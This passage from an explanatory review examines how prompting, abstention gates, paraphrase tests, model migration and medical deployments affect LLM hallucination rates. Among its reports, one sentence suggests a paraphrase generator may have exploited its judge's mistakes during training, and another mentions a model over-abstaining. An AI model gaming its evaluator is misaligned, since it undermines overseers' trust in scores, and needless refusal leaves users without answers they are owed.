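| ChatGPT from memory, citations added afterwards | 26.7 / 26.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 15.5 / 15.5 |

*Citation recall / citation precision, in per cent. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI asks for lists, and ELI5 asks for explanations.*

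On ELI5, about half of ChatGPT's sentences lacked full support from the passages they cited, although every passage was real. For example, a catalogue entry for *The Harbour Wall* may give 1987 only as the year the library bought the book. A sentence may also join two facts when the passage contains only one, or the passage may concern another edition. A program that checks only whether the cited entry exists will miss these errors. Finding them requires comparing the sentence with the text of the entry.

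Adding citations after the answer works particularly badly. The model writes an answer from memory, and a program then attaches whichever retrieved passage is most similar. On ELI5, ChatGPT's answers from memory contained more of the expected claims than its answers from passages (18.6% compared with 12.0%), but the citations supported few of the sentences in the answers from memory. Gao and colleagues found that many of these answers were correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage.

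A better method is to sample four answers and keep the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA this raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, but the same checking model both selected and scored the answers. When people scored a sample, recall rose by 4.6 points, compared with 8.6 when the model scored the same sample. On ELI5, human scoring confirmed most of the gain, showing a rise of about 9 points compared with the model's 10 or so.

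High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. A system that copies the first two sentences of the top passage and cites that passage scores almost perfectly, though it leaves much of the user's question unanswered. It would also repeat any error in the passage, as models in GRAB-RAG did with the wrong singer.

The models in ALCE are now three years old, but later researchers have kept its method. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same three datasets and checking model. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts nine studies that reused ALCE. The only other benchmark it found in more than one study, RAG-RewardBench, adds tests of abstention and conflicting sources.

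### Quotations that a program can match

Requiring the exact words lets ordinary code do part of the checking, by searching the source for the quotation. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes three kinds of search for an extracted value. An exact search gives the most confidence. A fuzzy search allows for differences in formatting and scores how similar the strings are. A labelled search looks for the value near words such as "Amount Due:", which also helps confirm its meaning.

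Fuzzy matching is risky for dates, since "2019-03-14" and "2019-03-19" share nine of their ten characters. It is safer for the model to copy the value exactly as shown, an instruction also in the OvisOCR3 prompt, and for the program to convert it to a standard format afterwards.

Requiring an exact match doesn't catch every error. In the library's letter, "14 March 2019" is a genuine quotation, but it is the date of the letter, not the publication date. A search for a label such as "published" beside the date would find none and could send the record to a librarian. Comparing fields can catch other mistakes. On an invoice, for example, the items should add up to the subtotal, and the invoice date should come before the due date.

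There is less evidence on whether asking for a quotation makes a model invent fewer values in the first place. *PhantomFill* shows that a model may decline to invent a quotation, but its quotation field allowed free text, which gave the model a way to decline. Without a source to copy from, the request can backfire, as it did when Weller and colleagues asked ChatGPT to quote Wikipedia from memory. A quotation rule is therefore better suited to prompts that supply documents. Its most dependable benefit is that the reader can check one line instead of a whole document.

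### Instructions to be brief

Developers also often limit the length of answers to save money and time. Le Jeune and colleagues tested the effect of these limits with 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, drawn from satirical articles and similar sources. When asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, one model named Italy and described a secret agreement that doesn't exist.

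Some prompts were neutral, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user". Others asked for a brief answer or one "in a few words". The researchers used four wordings of each kind. Three of the tested models also voted on whether each reply presented satire as fact. Of the 17 models, 11 did significantly worse when asked for brief answers, with drops of up to 20%.

Dora's explanation is that correcting a false assumption takes more words than accepting it. This is plausible, but a correction can be short. A model asked to name the first canine president of the United States can reply in a few words that there hasn't been one. The experiment doesn't test the explanation directly.

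The design also limits what the result shows. Each model gave about 446 brief replies and 430 neutral ones. Together these equal the number of questions, so each question was probably asked with only one kind of prompt, and the two groups contained different questions. With groups of this size, a difference of less than about seven points could easily be chance, so the six models with no significant drop may still have had a small one. The marking was also lenient when a question was serious and only its original answer was satirical, because any other reply passed, even a false one. All the models were older and non-reasoning.

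More importantly, the test gives each reply a single mark. A long answer with 20 claims, four of them false, has the same error rate as a short one with five claims, one of them false, but it gives the reader more false claims. The biography experiments by Min and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues also favour shorter answers. They don't contradict Phare, because shortening an answer can remove optional details that might be wrong, but it can also remove the sentence that corrects a false assumption in the question. A developer could therefore limit the length but exempt corrections, for example with "Answer in one sentence. If the question assumes something false, explain that instead." This wording would need testing.

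### Joining an instruction to a gate

The strictest rule about form blocks the answer altogether. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate, a program that withholds poorly supported answers. The gate measures three things, each between 0 and 1:

- $A$, the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority;
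- $P$, the overlap in wording between the answers to the question and to a rephrased version;
- $C$, the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text.

It then calculates a support deficit,

$$S=1-\frac{A+P+C}{3},$$

and blocks the answer if $S$ is above 0.55. The combined system abstains if either the model declines or the gate blocks.

Hintsanen wrote 50 test questions, ten for each of five situations. Only the first ten had an answer in the supplied text. The other 40 covered missing evidence, conflicting sources, passages that were related but insufficient, and users who demanded a confident reply.

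| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% / 38% | 98% / 0% | 80% / 20% | 98% / 0% |
| GPT-4o | 70% / 30% | 98% / 0% | 82% / 18% | 98% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% / 50% | 94% / 6% | 76% / 24% | 96% / 4% |

*Correct responses / hallucinations. A correct abstention counts as a correct response.*

Hintsanen concludes that neither part is enough alone, but on two of the three models the instruction alone did as well as the combination. On the third, the combination scored two percentage points higher, a difference of one question. The gate's scores are also less impressive than they look, because the correct response to 40 of the 50 questions was to abstain. A system that never answered would have been 80% correct with no hallucinations.

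The gate failed mostly on conflicting sources, where it let through 70% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The model picked one side and repeated it consistently in words taken from the text. With $A=0.67$, $P=0.46$ and $C=0.26$, the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these answers, $S$ is 0.54, just under the limit. The gate did better than the instruction on the answerable questions, letting all ten through, while the instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain on one.

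A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supplied text. It counted every answer as a hallucination, even correct ones, so a program that abstained whenever there was no text would have scored 100%. The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions. The gate blocked 98 to 100 answers from each model. Hintsanen describes this as a floor that doesn't depend on the model's ability, but the formula makes it nearly inevitable because $C$ is always 0 without a text. An answer then passes only if $A+P$ is at least 1.35 out of 2. If only two of the three samples agree, the answers to the rephrased question must overlap by about 68%, even if the model knows the fact well.

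The test also shows how much chance affects these results. The combined system should abstain at least as often as the instruction alone, yet on GPT-4o-mini it answered two questions that the model had declined with the instruction alone, probably because sampled replies vary between runs. This two-question difference is larger than the combined system's one-question gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the main test.

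Hintsanen reports 22 calls per question, although the steps listed in the paper add up to only seven. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the extra calls produced no more correct responses than one call with the instruction.

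## Testing the gain under rewording and on other models

Most of the gains described so far were measured with one wording of a prompt on one version of a model. People phrase the same question differently, developers edit their prompts, and providers retire models, so a gain that depends on the exact wording or model can disappear without anyone noticing.

### Running several versions

To test how far a new prompt's gain depends on its wording, a developer can compare it with the old prompt in four steps:

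1. Write at least five versions of each prompt that mean the same thing but differ in wording, layout and the order of any worked examples. Make the same kinds of change to both prompts.
2. Run every version on the same questions, and run one version twice to see how many answers change by chance.
3. Calculate accuracy, coverage and the error rate among answered questions for each version, and report the lowest and highest values as well as the mean.
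4. Count the questions whose answers differ between versions.

Suppose a new abstention rule lowers the error rate by 8 points in its original wording, and by 7, 5, 1 and −2 points in four rewordings. The average gain across all five wordings is 3.8 points, less than half the original gain.

If the developer improved the prompt by trial and error, the final comparison also needs new questions, because the best of several scores is likely to be partly luck. For example, if five prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, each score on a 200-question test will typically be off by about 3.2 points. The best of the five scores will average about 74% if these errors are independent. The inflation is usually smaller because prompts for the same model get many of the same questions wrong.

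### How a stable average hides changing answers

The fourth step matters because the average can stay the same while the answers change. The table gives made-up answers to five questions about publication years.

| Book | Correct year | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1987 | 1987 | 1987 | 1987 |
| B | 1992 | 1992 | 1990 | 1994 |
| C | 2001 | 2003 | 2001 | 2000 |
| D | 1975 | 1978 | 1972 | 1975 |
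| E | 1966 | 1969 | 1969 | 1969 |
| Accuracy | | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Every version of the prompt scores 40%, but book A is the only one the model always gets right. The model's answers for B, C and D change with the prompt, and it gives the same wrong year for E each time.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity: two versions of a prompt give different answers to at least one question in a test. They measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which any two versions disagree. For $n$ questions $x_k$, prompt versions $p^i$ and a model $G$, it is

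$$\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\bigl[G(p^i(x_k))\neq G(p^j(x_k))\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. In the table above, $\alpha$ is 60%. Self-consistency applies to a single question and is the probability that two randomly chosen versions give the same answer:

$$SC_k=\Pr\bigl[G(p^i(x_k))=G(p^j(x_k))\bigr].$$

If this score is at least 0.8, the question counts as "prompt-agnostic", or stable. With ten versions, nine matching answers reach this threshold, but eight do not. A stable wrong answer is a persistent error. Ganesh and colleagues class any question below the threshold as "randomness", even when the usual prompt gives the right answer, because another wording could give a wrong one.

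Unstable and persistent errors need different remedies. Rewording the question can expose an unstable error, but a persistent one will recur each time, so correcting it takes an outside source or better training data. In one example, the models had to choose a drug for a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its choice when the researchers shuffled the options. The tuned version, Llama 3 8B Instruct, kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of amoxicillin.

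### Persistent and unstable errors

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models on eight sets of questions. The table gives results for two of the models on three sets: TruthfulQA, Wiki-FACTOR (choosing the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage) and Med-HALT (medical questions).

| Test | What varied | Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of six worked examples, 50 versions | 33.0% ± 1.0; 21.8% | 39.3% ± 0.8; 17.1% |
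| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording, 10 versions | 50.3% ± 1.1; 47.1% | 48.4% ± 1.2; 42.3% |
| Med-HALT | Order of the options, 20 versions | 34.8% ± 0.4; 60.5% | 34.6% ± 0.2; 31.0% |

*Mean accuracy ± standard deviation across versions; then ambiguity.*

Llama 2 and Llama 3 had almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT, and it hardly changed between versions. However, Llama 2 changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions and Llama 3 on 31.0%. Accuracy stayed stable because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

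A question counts toward ambiguity if even one version gives a different answer, so ambiguity tends to rise with the number of versions, and rows with different numbers of versions are not strictly comparable. In an extreme case, GPT-J, an older model, changed its answer at least once on every question in a true-or-false test with 50 versions.

Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, as expected from a test of popular misconceptions. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat, although Claudette Colvin did so nine months earlier. Unstable errors were far more common on Med-HALT and often involved numbers. Ganesh and colleagues report that models consistently answered only 15–20% of the questions on these two tests correctly, although their accuracy was 25–30%.

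The order of the examples could also affect whether a model abstained. When asked who won the 2032 US presidential election, Llama 3 8B Instruct either replied "I have no comment" or named Donald Trump, depending on the order.

Ganesh and colleagues compared the average scores that four error detectors gave to right and wrong answers, and to stable and unstable ones. Across three tests, the scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. The paper's claim that detectors find consistency, "not correctness", is too strong, since half the comparisons did separate right answers from wrong ones. Still, a filter that withholds uncertain answers will probably miss many of the errors a model makes consistently.

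All these tests are multiple choice, and none of the models is newer than Llama 3, so the figures may not apply to current models writing free text.

### Retrieval and unstable answers

Adding documents generally made answers more accurate, but it also turned some persistent errors into unstable ones. Ganesh and colleagues used BM25, a search method that matches words, so paraphrasing a question could change which document it found. In one Wiki-FACTOR item, Llama 3 8B Instruct had consistently given 1992 as the year a bar owner retired. With retrieval, some paraphrases brought up a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model answered correctly. Other paraphrases did not, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

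That fall is an improvement, because the model now gets the year right some of the time, and asking twice could expose the disagreement. The change was harmful on another item, which the model had consistently answered correctly. Paraphrasing brought up unrelated documents, and the model sometimes chose a wrong answer.

For the same model on Wiki-FACTOR, paraphrasing changed the retrieved document for 73% of the questions with unstable answers, 45% of those with persistent errors and 27% of those with stable correct answers. This supports the idea that the search causes much of the instability. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the corresponding figures were 93%, 90% and 88%, a much weaker link. The researchers didn't check that the automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of the changes may have been justified.

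A developer can find the source of the problem by running the rewordings twice, once with a new search for each and once with the same documents throughout. If the answers become consistent in the second run, the search needs fixing more than the prompt does.

### Three prompts for naming authors

A study of academic authorship seems at first to show that wording matters little. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. If a reply has $M$ correct names, $H$ invented names and $U$ missing names, its main error score is

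$$HR_2=\frac{H+U}{M+H+U}.$$

If a paper is by Smith and Jones and the model names Smith and Brown, each count is 1 and the score is 2/3. For papers with at most two citations, the average score was above 0.98 for every model. For the most cited papers, it fell to about 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and to 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers then tested three prompts on 1,004 of the papers, using only DeepSeek-R1. One was the original, one appealed to the model to be careful for a researcher's sake, and one gave it the role of a seasoned expert. The average error scores were 0.864, 0.862 and 0.868. The link between citations and errors also stayed much the same.

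This doesn't show that the individual answers were stable. The researchers matched the three replies to each paper, but only to test whether the link with citations had changed. They didn't report how many papers received different names across the three replies. Even comparing the scores for each paper could miss changes, because two completely different invented lists would both score 1. The average score was near 0.86, so many replies were probably wholly invented.

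The result therefore agrees with those of Ganesh and colleagues, who also usually found stable averages. It also adds to the evidence that an expert role does little to improve accuracy. But all three prompts used the same worked examples and required a list of names with no option to abstain, so the comparison tested little more than a change of tone.

Another experiment suggests that a better prompt might have drawn out information the model had stored. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o could recall almost no authors unaided, but when it had to choose the right author list from four, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. Its score fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed far above chance. Zhong and colleagues conclude that many errors occur because the model fails to recall what it has stored.

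### Layout and worked examples

Other research shows that even the average can change. Ganesh and colleagues cite several papers showing that minor changes to a prompt's structure can affect a model's behavior, including a 2023 paper on formatting by Melanie Sclar and colleagues. The order of worked examples can also have an effect. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reports a 2022 result by Yao Lu and colleagues in which the same order gave 88.7% accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another. Lu and colleagues also ranked different orders on a 2.7-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model, and the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

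Newer models can still be sensitive to the choice of examples. On FEVER, Ganesh and colleagues gave each model 50 random selections of 16 worked examples. The base Llama 3 8B averaged 57.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points, while the tuned version averaged 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.3. With the base model, a lucky set of examples could easily be mistaken for a ten-point improvement from a new instruction, which is a good reason to test both instructions with the same sets.

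### Training for consistency under paraphrase

Developers who choose their own prompt still can't control how users phrase their questions. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find paraphrases that cause errors. They rewarded it for rewordings that kept the meaning, differed from one another and led another model to a wrong answer. They then tested eight models on rewordings of questions that the models had answered correctly in the original wording.

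| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% / 71% | 37% / 81% | 55% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% / 50% | 50% / 65% | 42% / 55% |
| GPT-5 | 10% / 26% | 8% / 18% | 6% / 15% |

*Correct answers lost with one paraphrase / with at least one of five.*

GPT-5 was much steadier than the other models, but for about a quarter of the SimpleQuestions items it had answered correctly, it still failed on at least one of five paraphrases. Ordinary users' rewording would probably cause fewer errors than a program trained to find them. But even with just one paraphrase per question, written by a small model without that training, Llama 3.1 8B lost 34% of its correct TruthfulQA answers.

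The figures have two biases. The test starts only from correct answers, so it counts answers that a paraphrase makes wrong but not wrong answers that a paraphrase would correct. The judge that checked whether paraphrases kept their meaning was also used in training, so the generator may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on such paraphrases of SimpleQuestions and tested it on up to eight new versions of each question. The table shows the results for paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V3, a different model from the one that made the training data.

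| Measure | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over paraphrases | 21.6% → 26.3% | 15.9% → 17.9% |
| Right on every paraphrase | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
| Right on at least one paraphrase | 42.0% → 36.0% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

*Before → after fine-tuning.*

The model became much more consistent, including on PopQA, which wasn't in the training data. But the share of SimpleQuestions items it got wrong in every wording rose from 58% to 64%, so some unstable answers became reliably right and others reliably wrong. If the model now repeats the same wrong answer, checking for disagreement will no longer catch it. The published measures don't separate abstentions from wrong answers, so they can't show whether the tuning made the model better at declining to answer.

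### Moving a prompt to another model

An optimised prompt may suit only the model it was written for. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used chess puzzles to compare six programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt or its examples and keep the version that scores best. The puzzles have clear right answers but don't test unsupported claims. The researchers then tried the best prompts from seven models, unchanged, on other models. Of 49 pairings, 31 did better than with the basic prompt, 16 did worse and two did the same.

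A large gain on the original model did not reliably predict gains on other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.3% accuracy to an average of 33.9% with the best method, but its selected prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a weak model that can only pick from the legal moves, improved the scores of all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, higher than any average reached with prompts optimised for DeepSeek itself.

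The researchers chose each prompt by its best score on the test puzzles, so the gains on the original models are probably somewhat inflated. When three of the models played from standard openings, their optimised prompts did not significantly improve the average quality of their moves.

Results on other tasks are just as mixed:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved system prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one text supports another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.
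- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples for each of six models. Most of the shortened prompts worked on other models, but one written for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five.
- In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions optimised for a smaller model raised a larger one from 72.5% to 80% on one reasoning task.

### Replacing a retired model

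The most relevant evidence for grounded answering comes from a customer-support system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system prompts its model to answer only from the supplied sources and to set a flag when it can't. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested the same prompt on possible replacements for Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement.

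| Model | Abstained: company questions | Abstained: HotpotQA | Change in correctness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.7% | 5.5% | – |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 4.3% | 8.0% | +12.8 / +8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 3.5% | +9.8 / +6.4 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2.1% | 4.0% | +4.9 / +4.8 |
| Nova Micro | 11.7% | 4.0% | −9.3 / −1.3 |

*Last column: company questions / HotpotQA.*

Correctness mostly held on other models, but abstention rates changed. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained less often than its predecessor on the company's questions and more often on HotpotQA. These rates cover all questions, so they don't show how many of the abstentions were warranted. Both of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models failed to produce the required format consistently, while Qwen3-32B needed only some examples of correct output to do so.

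The correctness figures are estimates. On the company's questions, the judge model accepted about 38% of the answers that people had marked wrong, so Casey and colleagues adjusted the results.

They then tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite. An automatic optimiser produced a version that raised correctness on the company's questions by 8.0 points, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 13.7. On HotpotQA the change was −0.5 points, even though the optimiser had trained on questions from that dataset. Abstentions rose on both sets, from 2.1% to 7.5% and from 4.0% to 7.5% respectively. Testing only on the company's questions would have made the new prompt look like a clear improvement. None of the five rewritten prompts was clearly better than the original on both sets.

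Newer models from the same provider can also break a prompt. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company's system for turning questions into database queries. Its prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% of them on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models sometimes made up column names, and GPT-4.1 needed explicit instructions for things its predecessor had inferred. The company had a year's notice before GPT-4-32k shut down, but only three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview.

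Rewritten prompts with more detailed rules brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. Because the company rewrote the prompts using failures on these tests, the score shows that the new prompts fixed the known problems, but not how they perform on untried questions.

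## Moving to medicine, law and other specialist fields

A prompt that works after rewording and on a different model can still fail on a new subject. Suppose the library opens a health desk and its assistant starts answering questions about medicines. The dose of an uncommon drug appears in far less training text than the author of a famous novel, so the model is less likely to recall it. Readers describe symptoms vaguely and leave out their age or the other drugs they take, whereas most tuning examples are complete requests with a definite answer. Answers also need to meet a higher standard of support, because a statement that is true for adults may be wrong for a child. The librarians can't check a dose themselves, as they could a publication date.

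### Good exam scores, weaker answers

Google's early work on medical questions is a well-documented example of moving instruction tuning into a specialist field, though its models are now outdated. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) compared the base model PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning on a broad mixture of tasks, on three multiple-choice tests. MedQA imitates the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams. PubMedQA pairs the abstract of a research paper with a question to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe".

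| Model size | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 25.7% → 35.4% | 26.7% → 34.5% | 34.0% → 67.6% |
| 62 billion weights | 40.9% → 46.1% | 43.4% → 46.2% | 57.8% → 77.2% |
| 540 billion weights | 58.9% → 60.3% | 54.5% → 56.5% | 55.0% → 79.0% |

*Accuracy before → after instruction tuning, with worked examples in the prompt.*

The benefits of general tuning carried over to medicine, with higher scores on every test at every model size. For the largest model, it added 24 points on PubMedQA, where the model reads the evidence, but only one or two points on the two exams, which depend on memory. FLAN's results on TriviaQA were similar, in that worked examples alone had already brought out most of what the base model knew.

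Asking Flan-PaLM to reason step by step didn't improve any of the three scores. Taking the most common of 11 reasoned answers raised its MedQA score from 60.3% to 67.6%, about 17 points above the previous record, but lowered its PubMedQA score from 79.0% to 75.2%. With 41 samples per question, withholding the 45% of MedQA answers with the least agreement between samples raised accuracy on the rest to 82.5%. If overall accuracy was still about 67.6%, roughly half of the withheld answers were correct.

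Flan-PaLM did much worse when it wrote its own answers to health questions from the public than when it answered exam questions. Clinicians judged 61.9% of its written answers to agree with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by other clinicians. Exam questions list the correct answer among the options and usually include every relevant detail about the patient, whereas a member of the public may ask only "Is blood in phlegm serious?"

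### Forty expert answers and a frozen model

Singhal and colleagues had too little medical data to retrain the model's 540 billion weights, so they left them all unchanged and used prompt tuning. Before a model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Prompt tuning adds extra vectors, which don't correspond to any words, in front of these. Training uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning but adjusts only the extra vectors. Singhal and colleagues used the same extra vectors for three collections of health questions, followed by an ordinary prompt for each collection that contained instructions, worked examples or both. They called this instruction prompt tuning.

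Five clinicians wrote answers to randomly chosen questions and dropped the examples they considered poor, which left 40. They often dropped a question because they couldn't give an ideal answer, for instance when the necessary information wasn't known. This removed cases that could have trained the model to answer "I don't know".

The resulting model, Med-PaLM, answered 140 other questions from the same collections. A separate panel of nine clinicians rated its answers alongside those of Flan-PaLM and human clinicians, without knowing who or what had written each one. The table uses the figures from the journal version, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023).

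| Clinicians' rating of the answer | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Shows correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Is wrong or unsuitable for some group of patients | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

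The only rating here that didn't improve is the one closest to a count of unsupported answers. Its rise from 16.1% to 18.7% is less than four answers out of 140 and could easily be chance, but the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is far too large to be chance. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM's answers were more detailed, so they omitted less but had more opportunities to be wrong. Only one clinician rated each answer. The test questions also resembled the training questions, so the results don't show how Med-PaLM would do on other kinds of medical question.

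Later medical models got higher scores, but so did general ones. Med-PaLM 2, which Google built on a newer base model, reached 86.5% on MedQA in 2023, according to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, while the general-purpose GPT-4 passed 90%. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Med-PaLM 2 also beat its predecessor on long answers. Claude Fable 5, another general model, now scores near 97% excluding refusals, so MedQA leaves little room to distinguish between leading models.

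Medical training doesn't guarantee accurate work with medical documents either. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) tested models on reports of operations to remove blood clots from stroke patients' brains. The four models it checked for hallucinations, including the medical model BioMistral-7B, had rates of 23% to 25%. Almost half of the errors put the blood vessel on the wrong side. BioMistral twice misreported how long the procedure took to restore blood flow.

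### False details in a patient's case

A model that reads doctors' notes may build on the mistakes in them. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 fictional cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that doesn't exist. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. They then repeated the test with a cautionary prompt, which EMARKETER describes as a warning that some of the information might be inaccurate.

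| Model | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 (follow-up study) | 65% | 7.67% |

*Share of cases in which the model elaborated on the invented detail.*

The warning reduced errors by a third on average and by more than half for GPT-4o, the best result among the six models. GPT-4o still accepted nearly one in four invented details. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, didn't help significantly. This would be expected if accepting the detail was already the model's most likely response. Shorter cases produced slightly more errors.

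These rates come only from cases with an invented detail, so they don't measure how often the warning makes a model reject something real, such as a rare disease that a doctor mentions. A tester could measure this by writing each case twice, once with the invented detail and once with an obscure real test or disease in its place. Without such pairs, a tester can't rule out that some of GPT-4o's improvement came from indiscriminate doubt, similar to Phi-4-mini's over-abstention in GRAB-RAG.

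The same research group tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025). The figures in the table come from OwnYourAI's *New model, old risks*, a company's summary of that study. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the warning but much better with it. ICT&Health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the hallucination rate on medical questions fell from 15.8% for GPT-4o to 1.6% for GPT-5. Both results can be right, because a model may recall medical facts well and still accept false details in a user's prompt. A developer whose users paste in case notes should therefore give more weight to the planted-detail results.

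HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a later experiment that tested models on false claims from online forums, simulated cases and real hospital discharge notes to which researchers had added one false recommendation. Models accepted more of the false claims when the claims were written in authoritative clinical prose. Hospital systems mostly process clinical prose, so testing them only on chatty questions from the public may underestimate their errors.

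Models can also invent findings when evidence is missing. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked medical questions without the accompanying images. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up diagnoses in 18% of cases, based on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

### Revising a prompt against doctors' error counts

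The most detailed public record of prompt revision in medicine is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), by a team largely at Tortus AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes. The team used GPT-4-32k to turn 25 transcripts of mock consultations into notes, and repeated this in 18 experiments with different prompts or procedures. For each note, two of the 50 doctors they recruited compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

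Across all the experiments, 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were hallucinations. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so there was one hallucination for every 2.4 notes. The doctors classed 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of omissions. In 30% of the hallucinations, the note contradicted the consultation, for example by denying a symptom that the patient had.

| Change to the prompt or procedure | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
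|---|---|---|---|
| New template and style rules, with "unknown" as an option | 4 → 1 (major only) | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extract a list of facts first, then write the note | 9 → 54 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Add style rules and fixed headings to a JSON format | 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

*Total errors in 25 notes, before → after.*

The original prompt told the model that every decision was "life or death and must be 100% accurate". The first revision dropped that line, asked for all important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and let the model mark a problem's status as "unknown". The result fits the earlier evidence that giving a model a way to mark information as missing works better than urging it to be careful, although the researchers changed too much at once to isolate the cause.

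Extracting facts first was meant to make the notes more precise, but it increased hallucinations sixfold. In the second step, the model wrote the note from the extracted list, so it couldn't recover anything the list had left out, and a short fact can lose the context that gave it meaning. Splitting the work can also help. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), dividing decisions about stroke treatment among several model agents lowered the average hallucination rate of six models from 33.6% to 20.6% and omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%. A chain of prompts therefore needs to be tested in each field, and even the improved error rates in the stroke study are too high for unsupervised use.

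Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts produced fewer errors than doctors do. Their figures for doctors come from an earlier study, which found one error and four omissions per human-written note. Different people judged those notes, so the comparison is weak. They also used the same 25 transcripts to revise the prompts and to measure the improvement, which favours the final prompts. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, a difference of only three sentences. The prompts also need retesting on another model, because OpenAI has retired GPT-4-32k.

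*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, of which only two tested their systems on data from another institution or population and one analysed the risk to patients. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) found that only two of 11 studies in dementia care had measured hallucinations.

### Real legal sources, wrong conclusions

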